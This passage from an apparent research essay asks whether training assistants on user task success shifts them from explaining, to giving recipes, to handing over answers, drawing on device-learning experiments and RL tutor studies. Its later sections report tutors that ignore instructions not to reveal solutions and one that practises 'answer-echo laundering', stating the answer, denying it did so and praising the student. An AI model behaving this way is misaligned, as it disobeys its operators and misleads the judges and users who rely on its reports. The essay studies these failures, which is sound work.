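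Experiments usually agree with premise 3. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on maths solutions in three formats (two kinds of program code and ordinary prose), then rewarded correct answers regardless of format. The models still soon settled on one format. One model at first wrote 28% of its solutions in the more accurate code format and 62% in the other, but switched almost entirely to the more accurate one within one pass through the training problems. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the prose solutions at about the same accuracy.

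The model usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the less accurate code format in the initial training data, the model settled on that format instead and ended up with lower accuracy. Premise 3 is therefore a strong tendency, and where recipes and explanations score almost the same, the model's earlier training may determine which it favours. These experiments also tested models that solve problems by themselves, and none tracked whether a model gave its users recipes or explanations.

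Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward for each outcome by how common that outcome is, so that each outcome's share would be proportional to its reward. In the example with 5% altered tasks, recipes would settle at 52% and explanations at 48%. This would preserve explanations, but the assistant would give them almost at random, regardless of which users need them.

### Training on varied tasks

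Varied training tasks may solve the problem without a change to the reward, but this depends on when the variation appears. Even if the assistant practises on thousands of different spreadsheets, a reply that works on only one of them is not necessarily at a disadvantage.

The assistant usually sees the task before it replies, so it can write a new recipe for each spreadsheet, and training on varied spreadsheets only teaches it to write many recipes. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how a model adapts to a mixture of tasks. They taught a small model arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model learned two methods, working forwards and working backwards, and at first chose between them at random.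 Working forwards suits the first kind of problem and working backwards suits the second, so about half its choices were poor, and it got about 80% of the problems right.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers on longer problems. Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of problem, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem. They repeated the training with the first kind making up 50%, 75% and 90% of the problems, and each time the model worked forward on a matching share. It kept using the rarer method even when only 10% of problems called for it, because that method still worked better on them.

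If a recipe scores highest on every kind of task, adding more kinds does not favour explanations. But if the assistant can recognise from the request that the task is likely to change, it can learn to explain in just those cases. For example, a user might mention that they do the task every month and the columns keep moving. In the invented example, an assistant that gave explanations for altered tasks and recipes for the rest would score 0.94 with only 5% altered tasks, compared with 0.91 for recipes alone. The one-in-six threshold applies only when the assistant cannot tell altered tasks from the rest in advance.

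Variation after the help has a different effect, because a recipe for the original task no longer fits. The altered tasks in the example are of this kind, and a plain reward for task success will count them if they occur during training. They are rare if the simulated user's task is fixed at the start of the conversation, and even when a task does change, the user can normally ask for a new recipe. A designer can deliberately add such variation by testing the user after the help has ended. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) does this by training a tutor on how much a simulated student gains on a post-test.

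The order of training may also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models that had learned only one of the two methods. These models never learned the other method and made essentially no progress on the problems that needed it. This was a small model on an artificial task, so the result may not carry over to a large assistant that has read millions of explanations. But reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. If months of training on fixed tasks have made explanations very rare, there will be few to reward after a later switch to changing tasks.

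## Whether recipes fail when the task changes

Premise 4 is that recipes fail on variations of the task. In the invented example, users given a recipe succeeded on 20% of altered tasks, and users given an explanation succeeded on 70%. Experiments on instruction can test whether real people show a similar gap, and psychologists were running such experiments decades before anyone trained an AI assistant.

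A clean test would teach two groups the same steps, explain the reasons to only one group, remove the help, and then change the task. Few experiments do all of this. Many compare more instruction with less, or retest people on the task they already learned. The usual expectation is a trade-off in which instructions that closely match the task help people do it the first time, while more general instructions, which leave some of the thinking to the reader, help them learn and adapt.

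### A control panel with and without an explanation

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, came close to a clean test of whether recipes fail when the task changes. They built a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. People learned ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for a device with a fault. Some faults still let the light flash if people used a different sequence, but for others the right response was to report the fault and switch off.

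Forty people took part, twenty in each group. The rote group learned the procedures as bare sequences of actions. The explanation group first learned how the device works inside, which Kieras and Bovair call a device model. They read that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship through a booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The knob selects which accumulator feeds the phasers, and each accumulator has its own firing button. The explanation group also studied a diagram of the system and had to answer every question in a quiz correctly. Both groups then had the same training in the steps, so the experiment compares learning a recipe alone with learning it after an explanation.

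| | Rote group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 s | 194 s |
| Correct straight after training | 70% | 82% |
| Correct when asked to take shortcuts | 61% | 80% |
| Correct a week later | 71% | 79% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 20.1 s | 16.8 s |

The explanation made the steps quicker to learn, but people spent more time on it than they saved. They spent an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, on the device model and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, later called the two amounts roughly the same, although the first is about 50% larger. At that rate, people would have needed to learn about fifteen procedures to save as much time as they spent on the explanation.

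Most of the saving came from three procedures. In two of them, people had to switch to the other accumulator because the first had failed. The rote group took 390 and 380 seconds to learn these two, and the explanation group took 183 and 137. Some of that gain may have come from a rule rather than from understanding, because just before the fault procedures the explanation group read that they would try the other accumulator whenever one seemed faulty. The rote group was not told this.

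The shortcuts bear most directly on premise 4. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the fault procedures inefficient. If the booster was dead, for example, the taught procedure took seven steps because it still included the steps for firing before the fault was reported. But the booster's light stays dark when the power is switched on, so four steps are enough: switch on, report the fault, switch off and type "F" for finished.

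When Kieras and Bovair asked people to shorten the procedures where they could, the explanation group took a shortcut in about 60% of the trials that allowed one and stayed about as accurate as before. The rote group took a shortcut in about 16% of those trials, and their overall accuracy fell by nine percentage points. A week later, when nobody asked for shortcuts, the rote group's accuracy was back to its original level. So they still remembered their recipes, but many couldn't change a recipe and still have it work.

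Other results from the same experiment are less favourable to explanations. A week after training, the rote group got the two procedures for a working device right 95% and 87% of the time, so a recipe was nearly enough for the familiar tasks. When the phasers themselves were broken, the rote group was right only 21% of the time after a week, and the explanation group only 11%. The main accumulator's light was on, which meant the fault had to be further along, but most people in both groups tried the secondary accumulator anyway.

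In 28% of the explanation group's errors, participants decided that the device could not work and never pressed the firing button, compared with 5% of the rote group's errors. Kieras and Bovair conclude that a device model can impair some parts of performance. People with a model will sometimes act on a wrong deduction from it instead of pressing the button to see what happens, as people without one do.

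The tests of accuracy treat about 1,900 trials as independent, although each person contributed up to 48 of them, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. This probably doesn't matter much for the gap in shortcuts, which is large, but it might matter for the difference in accuracy after a week, which is small.

### Working out the steps with no recipe at all

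Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing about accumulators helps people remember which button to press because they can infer the steps of a procedure they have forgotten. To test this, they gave ten new people the same panel but no procedures. Five had studied the device model and five had not, and all of them thought aloud as they worked.

The shortest way to make the light flash with the main accumulator takes seven actions. The five people with the device model took an average of 7.4 actions on their first attempt. One of them took nine because he first tried to fire with the power off to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was a sensible mistake given what he knew. Of the five people without the device model, one found the main procedure after 14 actions. The other four found the secondary procedure after an average of 26 actions, though it needs only five.

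In their comments, people with the device model gave reasons such as a component not getting power. The others searched from left to right or tried every combination, and all five said at some point that the device was unreliable. Three suspected the experimenters of tricking them, and one complained that "you guys are changing the rules".

When Kieras and Bovair introduced the faults, the people without the device model averaged 23.1 actions per fault in their first run, compared with 9.2 for the people with it. But the group without the model improved quickly, to 10.7 in the second run and 8.2 in the third. By then they were as efficient as the group with the model, which had averaged 8.4 in its second run.

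This experiment shows that an explanation can stand in for a missing recipe, as premise 4 requires. It doesn't show that people with a recipe fail, because nobody in it had one. It also shows that trial and error can make up for a missing explanation when trying things is easy and harmless. The panel had only a few controls, nothing broke if someone pressed the wrong button, and a light flashed as soon as they succeeded. Spreadsheets are also easy to experiment with, but mistakes in them aren't always visible. If the supplier adds a column and the formula still returns the third one, the price column may fill with plausible stock figures, and the user has no reason to start experimenting.

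### Which explanations help

The device model included a story, some invented physics, reasons for having each component, and a description of what was connected to what. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these in an experiment with 30 people, who again had to work out the procedures for themselves.

Some people learned how the controls related to the components and to the flow of power, and others did not. Within each of these groups, some got the *Star Trek* material and others got none. The people who got the story without the connections read several pages about matter and antimatter, ionised crystals and collapsing "energon rings", had a diagram to go with it, and passed a quiz on it. They averaged these numbers of actions before reaching the goal:

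| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the controls | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Information about the controls | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections made a very large difference. The apparent benefit of the story and its principles, a drop from 24.3 to 17.7, was not statistically significant. With only five people in each of those two groups, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that the principles were a poor substitute for the connections. The story added nothing for people who already knew the connections.

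Kieras also wrote a computer program to check that the connections were sufficient for operating the panel. It held the diagram as a list of facts and had about fifty rules, such as how power passes from one component to the next, but it needed no physics. To operate the panel, it searched for a route from the power source to the phasers and set the controls along that route. If that failed, it used the lights to locate the fault and searched for another route.

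Kieras concluded from this work that telling people how something works is worthwhile only if the information is specific enough for them to infer the exact steps and they gain something by inferring them. He used the first condition to explain why almost all earlier attempts to show the benefits of such knowledge for text editors had failed. They had probably taught people about the system in terms too general for them to work out which keys to press.

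The second condition rules out explanations that are specific but pointless. People can dial a telephone number without knowing about switching networks. If a programmer chose the keystrokes for closing a program arbitrarily, no explanation will help a user work them out. The spreadsheet's F4 key is also arbitrary, so an assistant can only state it. But a user who understands how cell references behave can work out where the dollar signs belong in a formula they have never seen.

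These conditions qualify premise 4. In the invented example, an explanation works on 70% of altered tasks only if it is the right kind. A fluent account of how spreadsheets recalculate, or of why programmers invented relative references, might help the user no more than a list of clicks. Such an explanation would do worse than a recipe on familiar tasks and no better on altered ones. This is another problem with rewarding an assistant simply for including reasons, since the developer could easily end up with explanations like the one about energon rings.

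### What carries over from the steps alone

Like the abacus lessons, a recipe can help with other tasks that reuse its steps, and another of the control-panel experiments measured how much. Kieras and his colleagues broke each procedure into small rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". People then learned the procedures by rote, in one of three orders, without being told how the device worked. For each procedure in each order, the researchers used a computer model to count the rules that had not appeared in earlier procedures.

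That count explained 69% of the variation in training times, and it predicted how long a person would spend on a procedure better than that person's own average did. The learners also seemed to recognise familiar steps at once. On their first reading of a new procedure, they passed quickly over those steps and studied only the new ones.

A spreadsheet user who has followed one set of clicks will likewise get through the next set faster, because selecting, pasting and dragging don't change. But the learners in this study always had written instructions for the new procedure, so their faster learning doesn't show that they could have managed without instructions.

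People also generalise from instructions more readily than premise 4 suggests. In a separate study that Kieras describes, some people had to connect two indicator lights to a piece of equipment, one after the other, and could choose how much detail to read. Half of those without a background in electronics read the detailed steps for the first light, but very few read them for the second.

How well such learning transfers seems to depend on what changes. Healy, Kole and Bourne (2014) describe two experiments with computer mice rigged to move the cursor the wrong way in *Training principles to advance expertise*, a short review based mainly on work from their own laboratory. People who had practised with one faulty mouse did better at reaching new targets with the same mouse. But practice with two different faults, one that reversed vertical movements and one that reversed both directions,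 did not help people use a mouse that reversed only horizontal movements, which they had practised only in combination with vertical reversal.

Healy and colleagues suggest that skills generally last well but generalise poorly, while facts generalise well but fade. This would help explain why recipes can seem so effective. Someone who returns to the same task a month later may do it without hesitation, which looks like understanding until the task changes. They also give reason not to expect too much from teaching understanding instead. They list many ways to make training faster or longer-lasting but only a few that improve transfer, such as having people look for a rule that connects the examples.

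### When the kind of instruction makes no lasting difference

Two studies found that instructions had no lasting effect. In the macramé experiment reported in *Using instructions in procedural tasks*, 80 students each tied two decorative knots. Some studied detailed instructions first, some had them alongside the task, some got them after trying for three and a half minutes, and some had only pictures of the finished knots. A week later, 73 of them tied the same knots again using only the pictures, and the four groups took about the same time.

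A week later, the students who had followed detailed steps were no slower than those who had struggled, which counts against the popular idea that following steps teaches people nothing. However, the study did not compare steps with reasons, and because it used the same knots in the second session, it measured memory rather than transfer. The experimenters suspected that the knots were too easy to reveal a difference, since about nine in ten students tied each one correctly in the second session. They left open whether the groups would have differed on new tasks.

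The other study concerns what happens with a lot of practice. In *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions*, van Maanen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed 100 students pictures of objects, each of which required a press of either the left or the right key. Half the blocks began with a list of which pictures went with which key. In the other half, the students had to find out from the feedback after each press. Every picture came up 40 times. The researchers described the improvement in reaction time with a curve:

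$$RT = RT_0 + B\,e^{-\alpha n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of repetitions so far, $RT_0$ is the reaction time a person eventually reaches, $B$ is how much slower they are at the start, and $\alpha$ is how quickly that difference disappears. Instructions could in principle improve $RT_0$, $B$ or $\alpha$, but they reduced only $B$, and only when people had to learn 8 or 16 pictures at once. In those cases, people who got instructions started out faster, and the others caught up with practice.

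A second experiment, with 104 people in the analysis and 60 repetitions of each picture, also found no lasting benefit from instructions. This time $B$ did not differ clearly between the groups, although people with instructions were still faster and more accurate over the first ten repetitions.

The pairing of pictures with keys was arbitrary, so van Maanen and colleagues were comparing a recipe with no recipe, and their result is not direct evidence about explanations. They expect that instructions for more complex tasks may have longer-lasting effects. Their result does suggest that enough practice with immediate feedback can make the original help irrelevant. That is reassuring for someone who does the same job every day, but not for someone who has to get an altered task right in one attempt, without feedback.

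### How far the premise holds

Premise 4 is too broad. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a recipe fails when the changed task needs a step or decision that the recipe doesn't contain and that the user can't easily find by trial and error. Kieras and Bovair list similar conditions under which a device model is worth having: learning an unfamiliar device, finding a fault, pursuing a new goal, working around a breakdown, making a procedure more efficient, or reconstructing one after a long gap.

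For the price column, the premise that recipes fail when the task changes is convincing if the supplier rearranges the table or the user wants to copy the formula sideways. It is much weaker if next month's file only has more rows, if the new job uses the same clicks on a different sheet, or if the spreadsheet shows an obvious error that the user can fix by experimenting. It doesn't apply to arbitrary details such as shortcut keys, where there is nothing to understand.

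None of these experiments measured success on altered tasks in a way that could replace the invented 20% and 70%. The nearest real figures are the shortcut rates of 16% and 60%. The gap is similar, but these figures come from twenty people per group using one small panel, and failing to find a shortcut is less serious than failing the task. There is good evidence for the direction of the effect in tasks like this one, but its size in everyday use of an assistant is unknown.

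### Giving the steps and the reasons together

The invented example also included a reply that gives the steps and a sentence of reasons. Kieras and Bovair's first experiment supports this combination, since the group that did better had both. That group studied for nineteen minutes, but other explanations may not need as long. In Kieras's later experiment, which left out the story, the physics and the reasons for having each component, people worked out the procedures just as efficiently. For many tasks, one sentence about what is connected to what might be enough.

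A subgoal label, which is shorter still, is a heading that names what a group of steps achieves, such as "Keep the table in place when you copy" above the clicks that add the dollar signs. The user can see from the label what those clicks are for, and so which ones to check if the table goes wrong, though the label doesn't explain why the table moves.

Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, tested something similar in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A program guided players through building a bridge or a house, with 20 to 25 players for each structure and style of instruction. In one style, it dictated every block. In another, it only named whole parts, such as a railing, and players had to work out how to build them. In the teaching style, it announced that it would teach the player to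 build a railing, dictated the blocks, and used only the name from then on. These are the average building times in seconds:

| | Block by block | Teaching | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First railing of the bridge | 49 | 44 | 130 |
| Second railing of the bridge | 38 | 18 | 13 |
| Four walls of the house | 97 | 102 | 76 |
| First two roof rows of the house | 53 | 110 | 155 |

On the bridge, the teaching instructions didn't slow players down on the first railing and seem to have halved the time for the second, though the estimates are rough and their ranges overlap. Players given only the name took far longer on the first railing because its shape was unusual. They were then the fastest on the second, apparently because they had learned the shape by working it out themselves. Players also rated the teaching instructions higher overall than the block-by-block ones (3.4 versus 2.3 out of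 5).

Teaching lost its advantage when players built the house. Most people already know what a wall is, so naming it was enough and dictating its blocks wasted time. For the roof, the program produced a confusing sentence about a row of length four running to the top of a back right corner. Players who received it took two or three times as long as those who placed one block at a time. A label therefore helps only if the user can tell what it refers to.

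The Minecraft study supports using names to make a group of steps reusable, but not much beyond that. The second railing was the same as the first but on the other side of the bridge, the program was still giving instructions, and nobody explained why a railing had that shape. The study therefore doesn't show whether labels alone would let a user complete a changed task.

Another way to combine the two is to let users choose how much detail they see. Kieras compared step-by-step instructions with a menu that started with the overall task and let people open more detail as needed. On a familiar device, a radio, people using the menu took less than half as long. On unfamiliar devices they could be 39% to 71% slower, because they tried to manage with too little detail. Many electronics experts plugged a lamp into the wrong socket of a laboratory instrument they had never used, and spent a long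 time trying to make it work. People are apparently not very good at judging when they need the details, so an assistant that explains only on request will sometimes leave out what the user needed most.

In fading, the teacher makes that judgement and withdraws help step by step as the learner improves. An assistant could list every click the first time, give only the subgoal labels the second time, and give only a hint the third. This could help with both the current task and later ones, but it requires helping the same user several times. If the reward counts only one task, the assistant gets the most reward by listing every click each time.

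## How help turns into handing over the answer

Even when an assistant lists every click, the user has to follow the steps, and users make mistakes. Premise 5 is that the assistant scores even higher if it does the work itself and hands over the result.

### Every step left to the user is a chance of error

Suppose a task takes six steps, and a user does each one correctly 95% of the time. If slips are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the user's chance of completing the task is:

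$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

The assistant can raise the user's success rate by doing some of the steps itself, without improving its instructions. If it supplies the finished result, the user only has to copy it, which might work 99% of the time.

| Steps left to the user | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Six | 74% |
| Four | 81% |
| Two | 90% |
| One | 95% |
| None, only copying | 99% |

The chance of success rises with every step the assistant takes over, so training could gradually move towards handing over the answer. Explaining the steps raises the score less. If knowing the reasons lets the user notice and correct half of their slips, each step works 97.5% of the time and all six work 86% of the time, which is well above the bare recipe but still below the copied answer. Premise 5 is strongest for long procedures, where premise 2 was weakest.

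The calculation assumes that the assistant makes no mistakes. An assistant that got each step right only 90% of the time would complete all six steps 53% of the time, and the user would do better without it. There are also some steps the assistant cannot do, as in the virtual kitchen of Zheng and colleagues, where it could talk but not cook. Premise 5 therefore applies to tasks that the assistant can do more reliably than the user.

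The gap in success doesn't have to be large, because the training algorithm divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. Suppose four of the eight dialogues hand over the answer and score 0.99, while the other four give a recipe and score 0.74. After the division, the first four get +1 and the others get −1, and they would get the same values if the recipes scored 0.97. Scores also vary by chance, which can hide a very small gap, but a modest one that recurs across thousands of problems will still shift the model towards handing over the answer.

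### A maths tutor learns to tell

The most direct test of premise 5 comes from a maths tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained. The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Alone, the student model solved about 25% of the problems and the tutor model about 66%, so the tutor could raise the student's success rate a lot by solving the problems for it.

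After each dialogue, the student model wrote eight complete solutions to the same problem with the dialogue in its context. The main reward, $r_{\text{sol}}$, was the share of those solutions that reached the right number. Small additional rewards covered form, including 0.1 for ending the conversation early, which slightly favours getting to the answer quickly. Each run covered about a fifth of the 10,000 training problems and cost roughly $400.

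The tutor's instructions prohibited it from revealing the answer. When the researchers rewarded it for the student model's solve rate, with no penalty for revealing the answer, it learned to reveal it anyway. On 500 problems kept out of training, the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points after a dialogue with the trained tutor, compared with 11.3 points for the untrained tutor. A judge model from a different family found that the trained tutor had given away the solution in 89.5% of the dialogues, compared with 29.3% for the untrained tutor.

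If the student model started near 25%, a gain of 36 points would take it to about 61%, slightly below the tutor's own 66%. A student that mostly copied from this tutor would end up at about that level. But learning would also raise the solve rate, so the gain doesn't establish that the student copied.

One of the published dialogues shows what the tutor did. The problem asks for the sum of all values of $x$ that satisfy:

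$$(x^2 - 5x + 5)^{(x^2 + 4x - 60)} = 1$$

The tutor proposed to break the problem down together with the student, but in the same message it listed the three ways a power can equal 1, solved the equation for each, and added up the solutions to get 3. The student contributed nothing. The tutor handed over the answer, but it also gave the reasons, and a careful reader could learn the method from them. So the success reward did not stop the tutor from explaining in this dialogue. A stronger penalty on length might have removed the explanation.

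Other tutors trained with little or no penalty left the student only a trivial fragment, such as "2+3=?". This also counts as handing over the answer, even though the student technically produces it.

Some untrained models achieved similar success while giving away the solution less often. With DeepSeek V3 as the tutor, the student model gained 39.3 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 46.6% of dialogues. With GPT-4o, the figures were 33.1 points and 35.2%. So handing over the answer isn't the only way to reach a high solve rate. But these models are much larger and better at maths, which makes both their hints and the answers they give away more useful. The comparison doesn't show how they would change if trained with the same reward.

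He, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in medical teaching in *ClinTutor-R1*. They trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students towards a diagnosis. In early experiments where the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it prematurely. They called this the "spoiler shortcut" and responded by scoring the teaching separately from the outcome. They don't report how often it happened, so their account supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

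*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) identifies the same problem in a reward for written explanations. The reward's main term measures how likely the student model is to produce the correct solution after reading the explanation. A teacher could raise that likelihood just by repeating the solution, so a second term measures whether each step of the explanation makes sense given the student model's existing knowledge.

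### Putting a price on telling

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained tutors with a penalty for poor teaching, whose size is $\lambda$:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda \times (1 \text{ if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise } 0)$$

Judge models read the whole dialogue and give four verdicts, two on whether the tutor gave away the solution and two on its manner, so they can also reject a dialogue because the tutor's messages are too long or it does most of the talking.

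Suppose that handing over the answer gets the student to a solve rate of 0.9 and guiding gets it to 0.6. With no penalty, handover wins by 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its reward drops to 0.4 and guiding wins. In general, guiding scores higher if it costs less than $\lambda$ in solve rate. These are the results on the test problems:

| Reward | Gain in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
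|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Strict version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Strict version, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 made the largest difference, cutting handover by 64 percentage points and the gain in solve rate by only 5. So most of the handover had added little to the student's success, yet training without a penalty had still favoured it. Reducing handover further lowered the solve rate more, by nearly 10 points as handover fell from 25.1% to 5.4%. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained at 1, which breaks the trend but may be chance variation between runs.

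Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, a rejected dialogue should never score higher than an accepted one, because the solve rate can't exceed 1. But the tutors trained at 1 and 1.25 still gave away the solution in 18.4% and 15.1% of dialogues. One possible reason is that the judge used for testing was stricter than the one used in training. Another is that the algorithm compares dialogues in groups of eight. If the judges reject all eight, the penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't affect the comparison. Training then favours the dialogues with the highest solve rates, which may well be the ones where the tutor told the student most.

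The strict version avoids this by giving every rejected dialogue the same score, $-\lambda$, however well the student did afterwards. It reduced handover to 5.3%, but the solve rate rose barely more than it did with the untrained tutor.

In the last run, the researchers removed the solve rate from the strict version, so the tutor had to satisfy only the judges. Handover fell to 3.4%. This is good evidence that the rise to 89.5% came from rewarding success, because reinforcement learning on the same model with the same student pushed handover down when success didn't count. But dropping the reward for success is not much of a solution, because the resulting tutor was less useful than the untrained one, with a gain of 7.6 points compared with 11.3.

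### Why a later test found 83%

In October 2026, *The Assistance Dilemma* reported a new test of the publicly released version of the tutor. Two of the paper's three authors had worked on the original. On 494 problems, the released tutor handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues (95% confidence interval 79–86%), and its untrained base model did so in 93% (91–95%). The intervals don't overlap, so training probably did reduce handover, but by much less than the 2025 results for penalised tutors would suggest.

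The released tutor, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, may not be the model trained without a penalty, even though its 83% is close to that model's 89.5%. Its model card describes a tutor trained to withhold final solutions when that helps learning, which suggests that its reward included a penalty. The card doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, so the 83% can't be matched to any one row of the table.

The untrained model is a cleaner comparison because both tests used the same one. It gave away the solution in 29% of dialogues in 2025 and 93% in 2026, and only a change in the testing could have caused that difference. The problems are probably not the cause, since both tests drew them from the same collection. But the judge changed from Gemma 3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tutor's instructions changed, and the limit on dialogue length rose from 16 turns to 22, which gave the tutor more chances to give the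 solution away.

The largest change was probably in what counts as handover. The 2025 judge was told to reject a dialogue if the tutor gave the full answer at the start, revealed all the key steps in one message, or worked through the solution without involving the student. The 2026 rules in *The Assistance Dilemma* also require rejection if the tutor names the key method or formula before the student has attempted anything, even inside a question. Suppose a user asks for help with the broken price column and the tutor replies, "What happens if you put dollar signs in the table's range?" That would probably count as a hint under the 2025 rules, but it would count as handover under the 2026 rules.

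Other papers define leakage differently. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a tutor that says "20 + 4" leaks the answer to 2 × 12, because the sum is an equivalent form of the answer. The definition in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) includes narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step. It also depends on what the tutor is allowed to reveal, so the same text can be a leak in a guided exercise and acceptable in a worked solution.

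One dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance shows how difficult these judgements are. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was therefore 81, and the correct answer is its square, 6,561. The tutor, trained with $\lambda = 0.75$, led the student model to 81 and wrongly stated that this was the correct answer. It then claimed that it wasn't giving the answer away, although it just had, and asked the student for it. The student model replied with 81, and the tutor congratulated it on working this out on its own.

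In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and his co-authors report seeing the same trick often enough while developing their own tutor to name it "answer-echo laundering". The tutor tells the student the answer and then asks the student to repeat it. A tutor trained against a judge may learn to avoid only what that judge detects. This would explain why the penalty appeared to work so well in 2025 but much less well under stricter rules, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

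The original evidence for premise 5 still shows that rewarding success made the tutor do more of the student's work, although the new test raises an objection. If the untrained tutor already hands over the solution in 93% of dialogues by the stricter definition, a reward for success has almost no room to increase handover, and training without a penalty may only have made the tutor give the solution more openly. But the 2025 comparison applied the same rules to the untrained tutor and the one trained without a penalty, and a difference of 60 points is far too large to be chance. The comparison can't establish how often a tutor hands over the answer in absolute terms.

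### How far the result extends

This experiment made handing over the answer about as easy and rewarding as possible for the tutor. The student model was tested on the problem it had just discussed, could still see everything the tutor had written, and needed only one number. *The Assistance Dilemma* points out that if a tutor states the solution, the student can use it in the test. The paper's tutor was instead trained on tests with unseen variants.

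A tutor can't measure learning well by testing a student on the same problem with the answer in view. But an assistant rewarded for user task success is judged in almost exactly this way, because its user works on the original task with the assistant's replies on the screen. The experiment therefore matches premise 5 more closely than it matches ordinary teaching.

Copying is harder in many real tasks than in a maths problem with one numerical answer. A user can paste a formula into a spreadsheet, but one who needs to give a talk or repair a tap still has most of the work to do after getting a perfect script or plan. The student model also accepted whatever help it got, while a person who wanted to learn might object and leave. An assistant that drives such users away would lose reward, which could slow the shift towards handing over answers.

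The experiment also provides little evidence that an assistant first learns to prefer recipes and then moves from recipes to answers, as the argument proposes. Nobody counted how many of the tutor's replies were hints, explanations or recipes as training went on, and no run began with a tutor that mainly gave recipes. The untrained tutor already gave away the solution in 29% of dialogues, so training could have made those dialogues more common without a recipe stage. The step-by-step calculation shows that a gradual path exists, but not that training follows it. To test that, researchers could start with a tutor that lists steps and record at regular intervals how many steps the student still does.

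Simulated students can't show whether handover harms human learners. Some telling is a normal part of teaching. *The Assistance Dilemma* notes that in about 29% of their moves, the human tutors in one benchmark told the student the answer or solved the problem jointly with them. So a tutor that never tells is not the natural standard, although these human tutors are not necessarily a model of good practice either.

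### When users ask for the answer

The tutor in the 2025 experiment learned to hand over solutions even though the simulated student had instructions to let the tutor guide it towards understanding. Real users often just want the finished formula, and their requests could strengthen this tendency.

First, an assistant that tries to follow requests will produce complete answers more often during training, so there are more of them for the reward to reinforce. Second, users may not cooperate with an assistant that withholds what they asked for. Suppose one user in five gives up when given six steps instead of the finished result. The recipe's success rate then falls from 74% to 59%, while the answer's stays at 99%.

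*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) describes a way to test how well tutors resist requests for the answer. A simulated student tries to extract the solution, while the tutor tries to guide it without revealing the answer. Because the researchers designed the student to do this, its behaviour doesn't show how ordinary users act, and how much real requests push tutors from helping towards giving the answer remains unknown.

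Users can also ask the assistant not to reveal the solution, for example when they are preparing for an exam. The tutor trained without a penalty had that instruction, but training made it ignore the instruction because dialogues in which it told the student more tended to score higher. A reward for task success alone therefore reinforces giving answers to users who want them, but not withholding answers from users who would rather work them out.

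## Success with the assistant and ability without it

A reward for user task success is based on assisted performance, which is how well a person does with the assistant available. If assisted performance rose and fell with unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does alone, the reward would indirectly promote understanding and the argument would be much weaker. Simulated students can't settle whether it does, but several experiments with real people provide evidence. In most of them, some people practise with an AI assistant and others without one, and then everyone takes a post-test without the assistant.

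### What copying does to a score

Suppose a person can solve a share $s$ of some problems alone. With an assistant available, they copy its answer to a share $c$ of the problems and work out the rest themselves. If the assistant is right a share $q$ of the time, their assisted score is:

$$A = cq + (1-c)s$$

Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time, and every user copies its answers to 90% of the problems and works on the rest alone. A user who could solve 30% of the problems alone then scores 92%, and one who could solve 80% alone scores 97%, so a 50-point difference in ability produces a 5-point difference in scores.

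The order can reverse if weaker people copy more. If the weaker person copies 95% of the answers and the stronger one 30%, the weaker scores 96% and the stronger 86%. A person can therefore have a high assisted score and low ability even if the assistant has harmed no one. To find out whether the help also changes $s$, researchers must compare people who practised with it to people who practised without it.

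### Practice with GPT-4 in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that comparison for nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems, so the exam measured near transfer. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the pupils' grades.

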